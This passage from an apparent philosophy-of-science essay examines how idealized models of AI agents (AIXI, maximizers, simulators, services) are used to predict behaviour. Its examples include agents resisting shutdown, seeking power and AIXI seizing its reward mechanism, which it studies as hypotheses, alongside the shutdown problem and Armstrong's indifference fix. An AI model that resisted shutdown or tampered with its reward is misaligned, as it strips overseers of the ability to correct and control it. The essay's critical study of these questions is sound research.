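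| Bounded services | Not normally | Someone has given a service a job that continues past tonight and rewards keeping it running | The job |

The active predictor's row depends on whether the agent's surprise is still summed after shutdown. Surprise is never negative, so staying on for another step can't lower the agent's total expected surprise. If the sum stops at shutdown, the agent avoids all later surprise by switching off, and only the information it would lose could give it a reason to stay on. If the sum continues and the agent "observes" a blank screen, the result can reverse. For example, if the agent gives a blank screen a probability of 1% at each step, ten blank steps add about 66 bits of surprise, compared with about 8 bits for ten more steps of watching the lamp. The same kind of accounting choice determined whether Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI avoided death.

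Whenever a model predicts resistance, something in it has an aim that shutdown would frustrate, and keeps that aim long enough to resist. This is the common structure to be found in Weisberg's second step. The corresponding theorem is that, other things being equal, a system with such a lasting aim will resist shutdown if it can.

The theorem is less informative than the Volterra principle. It is hard to guess from the predator-prey equations that poison helps pests, whereas assuming "an aim that the shutdown would frustrate" already gives most of the answer. We mainly learn that the unconditional prediction that advanced AI will resist shutdown is not robust, since it depends in every model on an assumption about aims. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that such failures can usefully expose an assumption that modellers had overlooked. Here the failure shifts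 the question from AI in general to which systems acquire lasting aims of this kind, and the five models imply different answers.

Weisberg's third step, giving the mathematics an empirical meaning, is harder for models of AI agents than for models of fish populations. An ecologist can count cod, but researchers have no agreed way to measure an aim in a neural network. Levine says a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs has yet to be found. Models of AI agents also have little of the low-level confirmation that supports the Volterra principle. Fitted utility functions predict many of a language model's answers, but they did not predict how hard models worked for the outcomes they ranked higher.

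For the fourth step, one can vary how long resistance takes. If an aim has a 90% chance of surviving each step of a plan, it survives a three-step plan 73% of the time and a thirty-step plan only 4% of the time. A system whose aims drift, as the evidence of inconsistent errors suggests some do, might therefore refuse a single command but be unable to carry out a long plan to avoid shutdown. One can also add a competing aim, such as following operators' instructions. A system that gives this aim enough weight complies, as Gemini did once its instructions about shutdown were clear.

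### How independent are the models?

Suppose theorists filled in the missing details and all five models then predicted resistance. How much this should raise our confidence depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Assume that resistance was as likely as not beforehand and that each model is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of resistance rises to 98.6%. If all five predictions follow from one shared assumption, it rises to only 70%, the same as with a single model. If we considered these two cases equally likely before seeing the predictions, it rises to only 74%, because models that share the assumption are much more likely to agree than independent ones.

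The five models have closely connected origins. Turner led the work on the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power, then helped develop shard theory. Turner, Pope and Janus published their ideas on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The active predictor comes from neuroscience, but the translation formula shows that the first term of its objective is expected utility in another notation. On the question of shutdown, the active predictor and the maximizer may count as little more than one model.

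Models with a common origin can still serve as checks on one another. Shard theory and Drexler's services model began partly as criticisms of the single-minded maximizer, so their supporters had no wish to reproduce its conclusions. Shared assumptions matter more than whether the models' developers know one another, and the important one here is a stable objective. In the maximizer model, this assumption is both the supposed cause of resistance and a simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that a single assumption can play both roles. Testing whether the result depends on the simplification requires a model without a stable objective.

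Houkes and colleagues repeat Orzack and Sober's point that competing models can't be logically independent, because if one is true, the others are false. In 2018, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed a test that is more practical than requiring full independence. A new model is useful if it could rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. In this case, the rival explanation is that models predict resistance because theorists have put a lasting aim into them. A model with no lasting aim that still predicted sustained resistance would rule it out, but none of the five models does this. Schupbach's account suits experiments well, but Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that it extends to agreement among models.

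Climate science is a useful comparison because research groups around the world run dozens of models and compare the results. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what follows when they all make the same prediction. The prediction is probably true if at least one of the models is probably right about it. One could argue that at least one is probably right by pointing to the models' record on similar predictions, or by showing that they cover enough of the plausible assumptions. Parker found that neither argument could generally be made for the models of the time, because modellers hadn't chosen them to cover the range of uncertainty, and the models shared simplifications and known errors. There is still good reason to believe in global warming, since scientists have other evidence for it, including basic physics and a long series of measurements, but agreement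 among the models adds less support than it seems to.

Models of AI agents are in a weaker position than climate models on both counts. Climate modellers can at least run their models over the past century and compare the results with thermometer readings. Nobody has a comparable record of how well the maximizer, the simulator and the others predict the behaviour of successive AI systems. Nobody chose the five models to cover the plausible ways an AI might work, so they may also leave out an important possibility.

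Lehtinen's account of indirect support suggests that researchers could look for support in behaviour that they can already observe and that depends on the same lasting aims as resistance does. One example would be a system that returns to an unfinished task after long interruptions, without a reminder in its instructions or notes. If the models could explain this only by a lasting aim, observing it would lend some support to the prediction of resistance too. It would not show whether the system also had a stronger aim to comply.

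### Using different models for different questions

Scientists can also use incompatible models without looking for agreement among them. *Model Pluralism* (Veit 2020) distinguishes several positions on the use of multiple models. A fairly cautious one, which Veit thinks is becoming the dominant view, is that a single phenomenon has many aspects and different aspects need different models. Veit defends a stronger position, that scientists need several models for almost any one aspect.

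The cautious position is enough to justify using AIXI for one question about a language model and the simulator model for another. AIXI's method of prediction is a suitable standard for how well any computable predictor could do, on average, after seeing a given amount of data, but it is a poor guide to why the same network sounds like a careful doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next. The simulator model offers a natural explanation of that change, though it sets no limit on how well a machine can predict. A researcher can use both models without deciding which one the network "really" is, as chemists do with the rod and spring models of a molecule.

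But anyone who switches between models of AI has to know where each one works. The simulator model may describe a network well after pretraining but less well after months of reinforcement learning on long tasks. When two models give different answers to the same question, only evidence can decide between them. For example, one could keep the freight system's task the same and change only the character in its prompt. A large change in how it responds to a shutdown notice would favour the simulator model over the model of a maximizer with a fixed goal.

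Combining parts of two models is riskier than switching between them. For example, combining the simulator model's idea that a network will play a machine that fears deletion with AIXI's perfect planning leads to the prediction that the machine will find the best possible plan to avoid deletion. Neither model supports this prediction. In the simulator model, a character can plan only as well as the network that plays it, and the network may be imitating a character who plans badly. AIXI plans perfectly, but it maximizes reward and has no fear of deletion. The prediction that a perfect planner with a motive taken from fiction will appear therefore needs separate evidence.

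## Ideal agents as tools for clarifying concepts

A prediction that an AI system will resist shutdown is a claim about real machines, whichever model it comes from. But some developers of ideal-agent models say they aren't trying to describe any machine yet. They use the models to work out what words like "goal" and "decision" could mean for a machine. If so, it is too early to ask how closely a trained network resembles AIXI.

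Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *2018 update*, its then director Nate Soares calls the goal deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child might reason that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The mathematician Georg Cantor cleared up such puzzles by defining two collections as equal in size if one can pair off their members. Under this definition, subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. If we start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and remove every number from 8 upwards, eight numbers remain. If we instead remove the even numbers, a collection of the same size, infinitely many remain. Anyone who learns Cantor's definition can see where the child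 went wrong, even though it predicts nothing about the physical world.

### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's method for reducing confusion is unbounded analysis. The theorist first looks for a program that would solve a problem on a computer of unlimited size and speed, and only then considers real computers. A practical program may still be decades away at that point, but a theorist who can't describe a solution even with unlimited computing power probably doesn't understand the problem.

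Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also claimed to prove that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, but in chess no particular move follows from the position on the board, and the opponent's reply isn't determined either.

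Claude Shannon described a perfect chess program in 1950. It gives a finished game a value of 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backwards. The value of any position $p$ is

$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_{p'} v(p') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{p'} v(p') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $p'$ ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach. The number of positions to check is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program shows where Poe's proof fails: a machine doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose if it can consider them all.

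Shannon estimated that a computer checking a million lines of play per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. He therefore went on to describe programs that look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by rough measures such as the number of pieces left. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, in 1997, with the help of several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is considering another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without examining Black's other replies. The full search defines the value of the best move, and without that definition programmers could not prove that this shortcut never changes the value.

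Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess. They admit that in many fields working technology came before the theory. MIRI also grants in its update that people could build general AI without clear concepts, since evolution produced human intelligence with no concepts at all. They want the theory for the sake of safety, because engineers who can't say exactly what problem a system solves have only tests and intuition for judging whether it will behave well in new situations. How much that matters depends on how good the tests are, and we can't learn that from the history of chess.

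### Two ways to miss the problem

Theorists can fool themselves with unbounded analysis, because nobody can run the programs it describes. One mistake is to use a symbol for something they haven't worked out. For example, someone could define the best chess move as the one with the highest "ideal goodness", write this as $G$, and prove theorems about $G$ without ever saying how to calculate it. They would notice the gap when they tried to write the program.

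Yudkowsky also warns against simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. Suppose an AI system is designing a successor that should keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the system could simulate the successor in every possible situation and check each action. But a system that can predict everything its successor will do must be at least as capable as the successor, so this solution leaves out the important case, in which the successor is smarter. Yudkowsky therefore adds an explicit requirement that the first system be able to approve its successor without being able to predict exactly what the successor will do.

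One attempt to meet this requirement uses proofs. Each system acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. The first system would like to reason that its successor acts only on proofs, that whatever has a proof is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write $\Box S$ for "there is a proof of $S$" and $\vdash$ for "the system can prove". For any logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

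$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } \vdash S$$

A system that trusts every proof in its own logic accepts $\Box S \rightarrow S$ for every statement $S$, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that 0 = 1, and therefore that any action is safe. A system can consistently trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic has to be weaker than the last.

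Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. They expect real systems to rely on probabilities instead of proofs, but note that many of the same difficulties reappear in early probabilistic versions of logic. The proof-based model is as unrealistic as the one with perfect simulation, but it is more useful because it preserves the difficulty. In 2018 Soares reported having found a solution to the original version of the problem and promised a paper "eventually".

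### Four arguments for the research

People who defend this research don't all defend it for the same reason. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments. (This is Issa Rice, not the philosopher Collin Rice, who wrote about models that don't decompose.) They don't discuss idealization, but each argument needs something different from an ideal-agent model, so we can compare them with Weisberg's three kinds:

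| Argument | What the research has to provide | Closest kind of idealization |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that help with AI safety | None in particular |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | None of the three |
| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build at least one safe agent | Galilean |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts any agent, however it works inside | Minimalist |

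The argument from incidental utility is the most modest. For example, the researcher Wei Dai argued in 2019 that decision theory helps us understand how an AI system with a flawed way of making decisions could fail. Such an insight could come from any kind of model. Dai had already stopped working on decision theory by 2012, partly out of concern that it might speed up AI development more than it helped safety.

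Precise specification is Galilean because engineers would have to replace the ideal agent's impossible assumptions before they could build the agent. It has an advantage over ordinary Galilean idealization, since engineers can also change the system to suit the theory, much as Galileo reduced the resistance in his experiments. But we learn nothing from it about systems that engineers build in other ways. The prediction argument would also cover those systems, so it requires that differences in their construction don't matter. Wentworth, who supports this argument, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

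No argument on the list corresponds to multiple-models idealization, which uses several incompatible models of one system. Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that AI safety needs a portfolio of approaches, but that means funding several research programmes.

Deconfusion fits the taxonomy worst. Yudkowsky, whom Rice and Manheim quote, expects the benefit to come mainly from stating problems clearly and from the simplest properties of their solutions, while "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". A Galilean would expect to correct those aspects, not discard them. Demski doubts that the world contains a "true rationality" to discover, which also makes a minimalist reading awkward. Rohin Shah objects that merely being less confused is too indirect a route to safe AI, because engineers need a theory precise enough to build on.

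### Is the study of agents like the study of computation?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that the field is neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can study any axioms, whether or not they describe anything real, but agent theorists want to understand real agents. Yet they work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. Altair finds it hard to imagine a useful experiment, because powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and present-day AI models don't show the behaviour in question. Altair believes that people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. In chemistry, by contrast, nobody could have worked out what matter is made of from everyday experience.

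Altair draws a comparison with the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. The result doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, so it also applies to electronic computers, which nobody had built yet. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have developed the theory without knowing about transistors, if they had needed it.

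Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters on Altair's post corrected this, pointing out that Turing was working on a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable. The correction doesn't affect Altair's point that the work needed no experiments, but it makes Turing a worse example of someone who set out to develop a theory for a practical purpose.

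In the longest objection, a now-anonymous commenter argued partly that computation may be unusually easy to define precisely, and that many other intuitive ideas have never had a neat theory. I think this is a serious problem for the analogy between agency and computation. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in ways that looked very different, then proved that the definitions picked out exactly the same problems, which was strong evidence that they had found a real concept. Theorists of agency have no comparable result. Models of AI as a utility maximizer, a simulator or a bundle of services differ even on whether a system has goals.

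The objector also pointed out that we remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest, which is most of it. Another commenter, aysja, replied that people also forget most experiments, and that a few successes can justify many failures. Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory all began with abstract reasoning. The objector answered that such ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested them and thrown out the ones that failed. Both can be right, because people can get ideas from abstract reasoning and then test them to find out which to keep.

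The most practical objection is that Altair already has agents to study. Humans are intelligent and sometimes agentic, and researchers can easily question AI models as often as they like. If a theory of agency doesn't describe either, it is unclear why it would apply to the first powerful AI systems, which Soares himself expects to be a mess of tangled parts without a clearly separate goal. Turing's example supports this objection. In 1936 a "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations, and Turing justified his definition by analysing what such a person does with pencil and paper, so his theory applied to existing computers from the start.

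Altair replied that "experiments" didn't mean all contact with reality. While looking for theorems, Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions are realistic, and eventually aims for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, there was no such theory to test, and it might take several more. That is a reasonable answer for early research, but outsiders can't yet judge the research by its predictions. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offered a successful prediction, that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without extra training, but it concerns how systems learn rather than what they pursue.

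Mateusz Bagiński found the computing analogy helpful but suggested that agents might instead resemble complex systems such as ecosystems. Theorists can prove some things about these systems, but they have to study much of the behaviour through observation and simulation. Nobody knows in advance which comparison is right, so Altair's confidence that experiments aren't needed rests on a guess about what agents are like.

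### Does hypothetical pattern idealization fit better?

Some of this research fits well with hypothetical pattern idealization, the study of an invented situation to show how a pattern could arise. Rohwer and Rice hold that such a model doesn't need a target system, but that it must justify true beliefs about the phenomenon and show how those beliefs help explain why it happens.

Suppose two computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each can read the other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. The two programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of $C$, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do, and $C$ is true. This argument can be carried out in the programs' logic, which therefore proves $\Box C \rightarrow C$. By Löb's theorem,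 the logic also proves $C$, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, either program would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too, provided its logic proves only truths.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in 2014. They showed that programs can cooperate in a single round without having identical code or being open to exploitation. As with Hawks and Doves, the result shows what is possible. It gives no reason to expect trained AI systems to cooperate, since they don't search for proofs about each other's code.

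The three kinds of idealization fit less well when researchers are working on questions that nobody can yet state clearly. Maynard Smith and Price already knew what a fight, an injury and an offspring were when they invented their population. By contrast, Demski and Garrabrant ask what it means for Emmy, who is part of her world, to choose a better action than the one she takes. Researchers have to make progress on that question before they can model Emmy's choices. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and that term describes this part of agent theory better than any kind of idealization does.

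In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth illustrates what a good definition should do by imagining engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the signal and the secret would not be enough. If the secret $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device broadcasts $X^2$, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper learns whether the secret is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, is about 0.92 bits in this case. If the engineers make that zero instead, no analysis of the signal can reveal anything about the secret. Wentworth wants definitions of goals and agency that hold up equally well when a powerful system searches for loopholes.

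### How to judge conceptual work

MIRI conceded in 2018 that people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with few practical demonstrations. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over forecasting MIRI's progress in each research area. Such forecasts are useful only if people agree on what counts as progress.

Shannon's work on chess suggests some standards that don't depend on prediction. Shannon stated the problem so exactly that anyone could check a proposed solution. The solution refuted Poe's argument. Shannon also distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth from programs that follow only promising lines, and later programmers adopted the distinction. We can ask whether agent theory has produced similar results.

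Work on ideal agents has stated some problems precisely. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. If continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, it will try to prevent the press. Stuart Armstrong's method adds a bonus of 8 for shutting down after a press, which makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Soares and Fallenstein call this only a partial solution, partly because an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Because the problem is precise, we can see what the method achieves and where it falls short. Their problem of naturalized induction, by contrast, is to work out what learning problem an agent inside its environment faces, so the precise problem has yet to be stated.

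Agent theorists have also refuted proposals, including some from their own field. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical statements. The same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it, however long it runs. Other supposed refutations depend on disputed premises. Soares and Fallenstein reject causal decision theory because it recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself, but many philosophers think defecting is the right choice.

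Adoption is harder to interpret, because a research community can share a confusion as easily as an insight. Adoption means more when researchers use an idea to obtain a new result. For example, later theorists used reflective oracles to show how equally powerful agents could learn to predict one another, and Oesterheld and colleagues used logical induction as a starting point for their theory of bounded decisions. However, most of this use has been in agent theory and closely related work. Rice and Manheim found in 2022 that none of the academic disciplines involved had fully evaluated MIRI's research.

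By these standards, agent theory has made progress on several narrow problems, but its success on the larger one is much less clear. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) says that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel any closer, but also that nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was still confused about how to state the alignment problem precisely.

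## Disputes in which the two sides assume different kinds of idealization

Critics of agent theory have sometimes attacked claims that its researchers weren't making. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020 that he had done this a couple of times. In a comment on Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, he explained that when nobody has clearly stated a position, a critic has to work out what it is before rebutting it. (HRAD, or "highly reliable agent design", refers to much of MIRI's research on ideal agents.) Such misunderstandings could last for years if the two sides also disagreed about what a false model is for, because one side would keep pointing out errors that the other didn't think mattered. Three debates among AI safety researchers partly fit this description. None of the participants used Weisberg's terms, so matching their arguments to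 kinds of idealization takes some interpretation.

### Spherical cows and cheat sheets

In an online exchange about Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, Ngo said it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for humans would be the best arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants, and that people with such brains would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, so we can learn nothing from this policy about how actual people behave.

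Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that would eventually reach the optimal policy, so they should know what happens when an agent follows it. Theorems about optimal behaviour are also easier to prove than theorems about nearly optimal behaviour. Turner made a Galilean defence of the theory by comparing it to the spherical cow of the physicists' joke. One starts with the sphere and then considers which differences from a real cow are important enough to model.

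Ngo replied that the convergence proofs hardly ever apply to neural networks. They cover agents that store a separate entry for every situation, as Turner had acknowledged. But Ngo's main objection was that AIXI and optimal policies model the wrong phenomenon. AIXI performs brute-force search, which he called "a totally different thing that happens to look the same in the infinite limit". An agent with an optimal policy stored in a table likewise looks up the right action instead of using skill to work it out. Ngo compared such models to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list.

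Suppose one pupil has a printed table of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers, and another has learned long multiplication and never makes a mistake. They would give the same answers on a test with three-digit numbers, but on a test with four-digit numbers the first pupil would have nothing to look up. A teacher who studied only the pupil with the table would learn little about how the other one handles unfamiliar problems.

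If AI systems differ from ideal agents in this way, the Galilean defence fails, because correcting the ideal agent won't turn it into a good model of those systems. A minimalist defence also fails, because the model leaves out whatever makes a skilled system behave as it does in new situations. Appealing to universality doesn't help, since two systems can succeed equally well at familiar tasks and still behave differently in other situations. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI as an upper bound on average performance, because real systems needn't resemble AIXI for the bound to hold.

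Turner agreed that some conclusions about optimal agents don't carry over to real ones. If the laws of physics gave unlimited power to anyone who entered a particular series of 40 presses on two buttons, an optimal agent would enter it at once, because it knows everything about its environment. A real agent that tried one series per second might need 35,000 years to find the right one. Turner thought shutdown was different because, for most goals, even a human can think of a better policy than letting oneself be switched off, so a superintelligent but imperfect agent should be able to as well.

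This is a minimalist argument, because it treats perfect knowledge as a difference-maker in the buttons case but not in the shutdown case. Turner therefore used two defences that need different evidence. His later work with Tadepalli supports the minimalist one, since it shows that an agent can be far from optimal and still usually avoid shutdown, if it chooses by outcome.

Turner also pointed out that we can sometimes rule out a behaviour without knowing what will happen instead. Turner couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but was confident that Kasparov wouldn't allow a checkmate in two moves. That confidence depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win, and Ngo's last objection was that we don't know trained agents' goals in the same way. The goals they learn may be very different from the reward functions they are trained on. Perhaps neural networks readily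 learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan for outcomes, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power.

Turner agreed that this was important but considered it a separate point. Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, but added that the theorems still have interesting implications for the goals an agent uses in its own planning. If they had started by stating what the ideal agent was for, they might have reached the question of learned goals sooner. They would still have disagreed about it, because it arises for any theory that predicts power-seeking from optimization.

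### Momentum or fitness?

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate a frog's fitness from a few of its traits, because it depends on the frog's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. People with this mindset find it natural to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal decision theory, and to expect contradictory preferences to cause serious trouble. Ngo was sceptical of this mindset. He didn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he didn't count physics as a simple and powerful theory of biology.

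Ngo also asked how far we can extend a model that works in familiar cases. In everyday life, we predict people quite well by treating them as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. When we apply the same model to a much more intelligent agent, we may be like physicists who use Newton's laws as an approximation to relativity and go wrong only in extreme cases, or more like cavemen who rely on their physical intuitions to reason about outer space. This amounts to asking whether the corrections to a Galilean idealization are small.

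One researcher objected that fitness has an exact definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists study it mathematically all the time. Rohin Shah accepted that anyone who can estimate fitness can make very accurate predictions with it, and cited the Price equation. In its simplest form, for offspring that resemble their parents, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

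Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of offspring, a bar stands for an average, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ measures how much $z$ and $w$ vary together. Suppose half the beetles in a wood are brown ($z = 1$) and have three offspring each, while the rest are green ($z = 0$) and have one. The average number of offspring is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the share of brown beetles rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. But the equation doesn't explain why brown beetles have three offspring. Similarly, expected-utility theory predicts an agent's choices from its beliefs and utilities but doesn't specify what those are.

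Abram Demski replied that Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but that this made little difference to whether anyone should study it. He argued that biologists who notice how much different animals have in common should want to invent the theory of evolution, even if they can't write down any animal's fitness.

Shah answered that people can't build much on an imprecise theory. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that people working on the next one don't have to think about it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can count on getting the sum without thinking about how the machine adds. If each of ten layers worked only 95% of the time, the whole system would work about 60% of the time. Shah also thought that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study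 animals that take them rather than the mathematics of fitness.

Demski thinks high confidence can also come from an argument with few assumptions, each of which is very likely to be true. Computer security engineers, who don't usually have an exact model of the attacker, look for arguments of this kind. If an argument rests on three assumptions that are each 99% certain, its conclusion is at least 97% certain.

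Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females supports Demski to some extent. It uses the theory of fitness to make a precise prediction without calculating any particular animal's fitness. But it works because most details of the animals cancel out, and nobody has shown that the details of AI systems cancel out in the same way where their goals are concerned.

This debate fits the hypothesis of mismatched standards best. Shah wanted a theory with errors small enough to build on, which is close to what a Galilean promises. Demski wanted to explain a pattern and to be less confused about it. Demski thought it plausible that Ngo's essay had made the discussion worse by persuading many people that their disagreement was about realism.

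When Shah and Demski compared their views directly, they found that they agreed on more than they had expected. Both thought researchers could learn more about ideal agents, and Shah partly agreed that this would help people build AI systems they understand better. Both doubted that the results would come in time, but Demski worked on the theory anyway because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it.

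In 2020 Ngo restated the core disagreement as how much we can learn about the AI systems that people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. This is a better question than whether intelligence resembles momentum, because a theory can be mathematically exact at the limit and still mislead us about everything short of it. Laymon's condition for carrying conclusions over from an idealization raises the same question. Ngo has since changed his mind about realism and says he now endorses something very close to it. He and Turner have each moved towards the other's former position, though on somewhat different questions.

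### Modelling an agent or building one

People who take ideal agents seriously can also misunderstand one another. *Modeling versus Implementation* argues for modeling superintelligent agents to predict what they would do. AIXI, for example, would probably seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. AIXI's assumptions are explicit, so anyone can see where it differs from a trained system. *Modeling versus Implementation* treats unlimited computation as a roughly appropriate assumption for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with, and favors models with reflective oracles for agents that reason about their equals. It also expresses doubt that a single true theory of agency exists. Choosing a model to suit the situation is close to multiple-models idealization.

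The essay contrasts this approach with that of researchers close to MIRI, who the author thinks hope to turn their theories into working programs one day. Demski, for instance, would like to implement a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations. This aim calls for Galilean idealization, as does the argument from precise specification.

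A commenter replied that the two aims lie on a spectrum and described four points along it. The last column of the table adds the kind of idealization closest to each point.

| What the theorems are about | Relation to the real AI system | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| The exact algorithm in the AI | None needed: they are the same | None |
| An algorithm that could run in theory but is impractical | Conceptually very close, with good arguments that the differences don't affect safety | Galilean, with a small gap |
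| An algorithm that inspired the real one | Rules of thumb do much of the work | Galilean, with an unknown gap |
| An ideal such as AIXI | Little direct resemblance, but some reason to expect similar properties | Minimalist, if the reason is a shared cause |

The commenter thinks safety research should get as close to the top row as possible, and sees the bottom row as useful for demonstrating threats and as a backup plan. The essay's author doubts that anyone will get above the lower two rows. The commenter is more hopeful, and suggests letting an unproven method propose answers if each comes with a proof that it is correct. For example, a neural network might output that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the network found the factors.

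The author is fairly comfortable using abstract models to show that a safety plan will fail, but wants much more evidence before concluding that a plan will work. This asymmetry is sensible, because one flaw is enough to make a plan fail. But a model can also predict failures that won't happen. Suppose a developer protects an AI's reward mechanism with a random 200-bit password and stores only a scrambled version, which nobody can unscramble except by guessing. AIXI could try every possible password before its next move and find the right one. A machine that made a trillion guesses per second would need more than $10^{40}$ years, even if it were far more intelligent than anyone it dealt with. A prediction of failure from AIXI is therefore convincing only if the failure doesn't depend on impossible amounts of computation.

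Another commenter (presumably David Manheim, since the commenter mentions helping Issa Rice write a paper on how the research could be useful) denied that MIRI had intended to build agents based on Bayesian decision theory. The commenter described building a reliable agent as an eventual goal, much as a high-school physics student may hope to build rockets, and said the immediate aim was to find out what researchers didn't know.

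Issa Rice reports that people at MIRI often defended their research as a way to become less confused, but seemed to say different things elsewhere. They sometimes gave examples, such as the work of Turing and Shannon, that were precise mathematical theories. A reader could reasonably mistake those examples for a promise of a theory that engineers could build from, and judge the research by whether it was delivering one.

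### Which objections tell against which kind

| Objection | Galilean | Minimalist | Multiple-models | Clarifying concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No real system is like that" | Tells if nobody can correct the falsehood or estimate the error | Tells only if the falsehood concerns a difference-maker | Tells if every model shares the falsehood | Doesn't tell by itself |
| "It makes no predictions" | Tells, since corrections should bring predictions closer to measurements | Tells if nobody can say when the phenomenon should appear | Tells if the whole collection makes none | Doesn't tell, but the work then needs another test |
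| "Other models disagree" | Tells if the other model is a more accurate version | Tells if the other model has the same causes but not the phenomenon | Tells only if they disagree on the question at hand and nobody knows which to trust | Tells if they give the concept incompatible meanings |
| "It models a different phenomenon" | Tells | Tells | Tells against using that model for that question | Tells if the definition misses the concept people wanted to clarify |

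"No real system is like that" is the most common objection and often the weakest. A commenter on Issa Rice's post gives the example of economists, who know that people aren't perfectly rational but can begin to estimate how wrong the rational model is. They can't yet do this for the more realistic theories of behavioural economics, so the less accurate model may be more useful. A Galilean defender of agent theory has no such estimate of how wrong the theory is about long-term behaviour.

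Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, relied partly on the objection about predictions in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey had found no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Dewey added that even if one can describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, doing so may not help anyone understand how it works or might fail.

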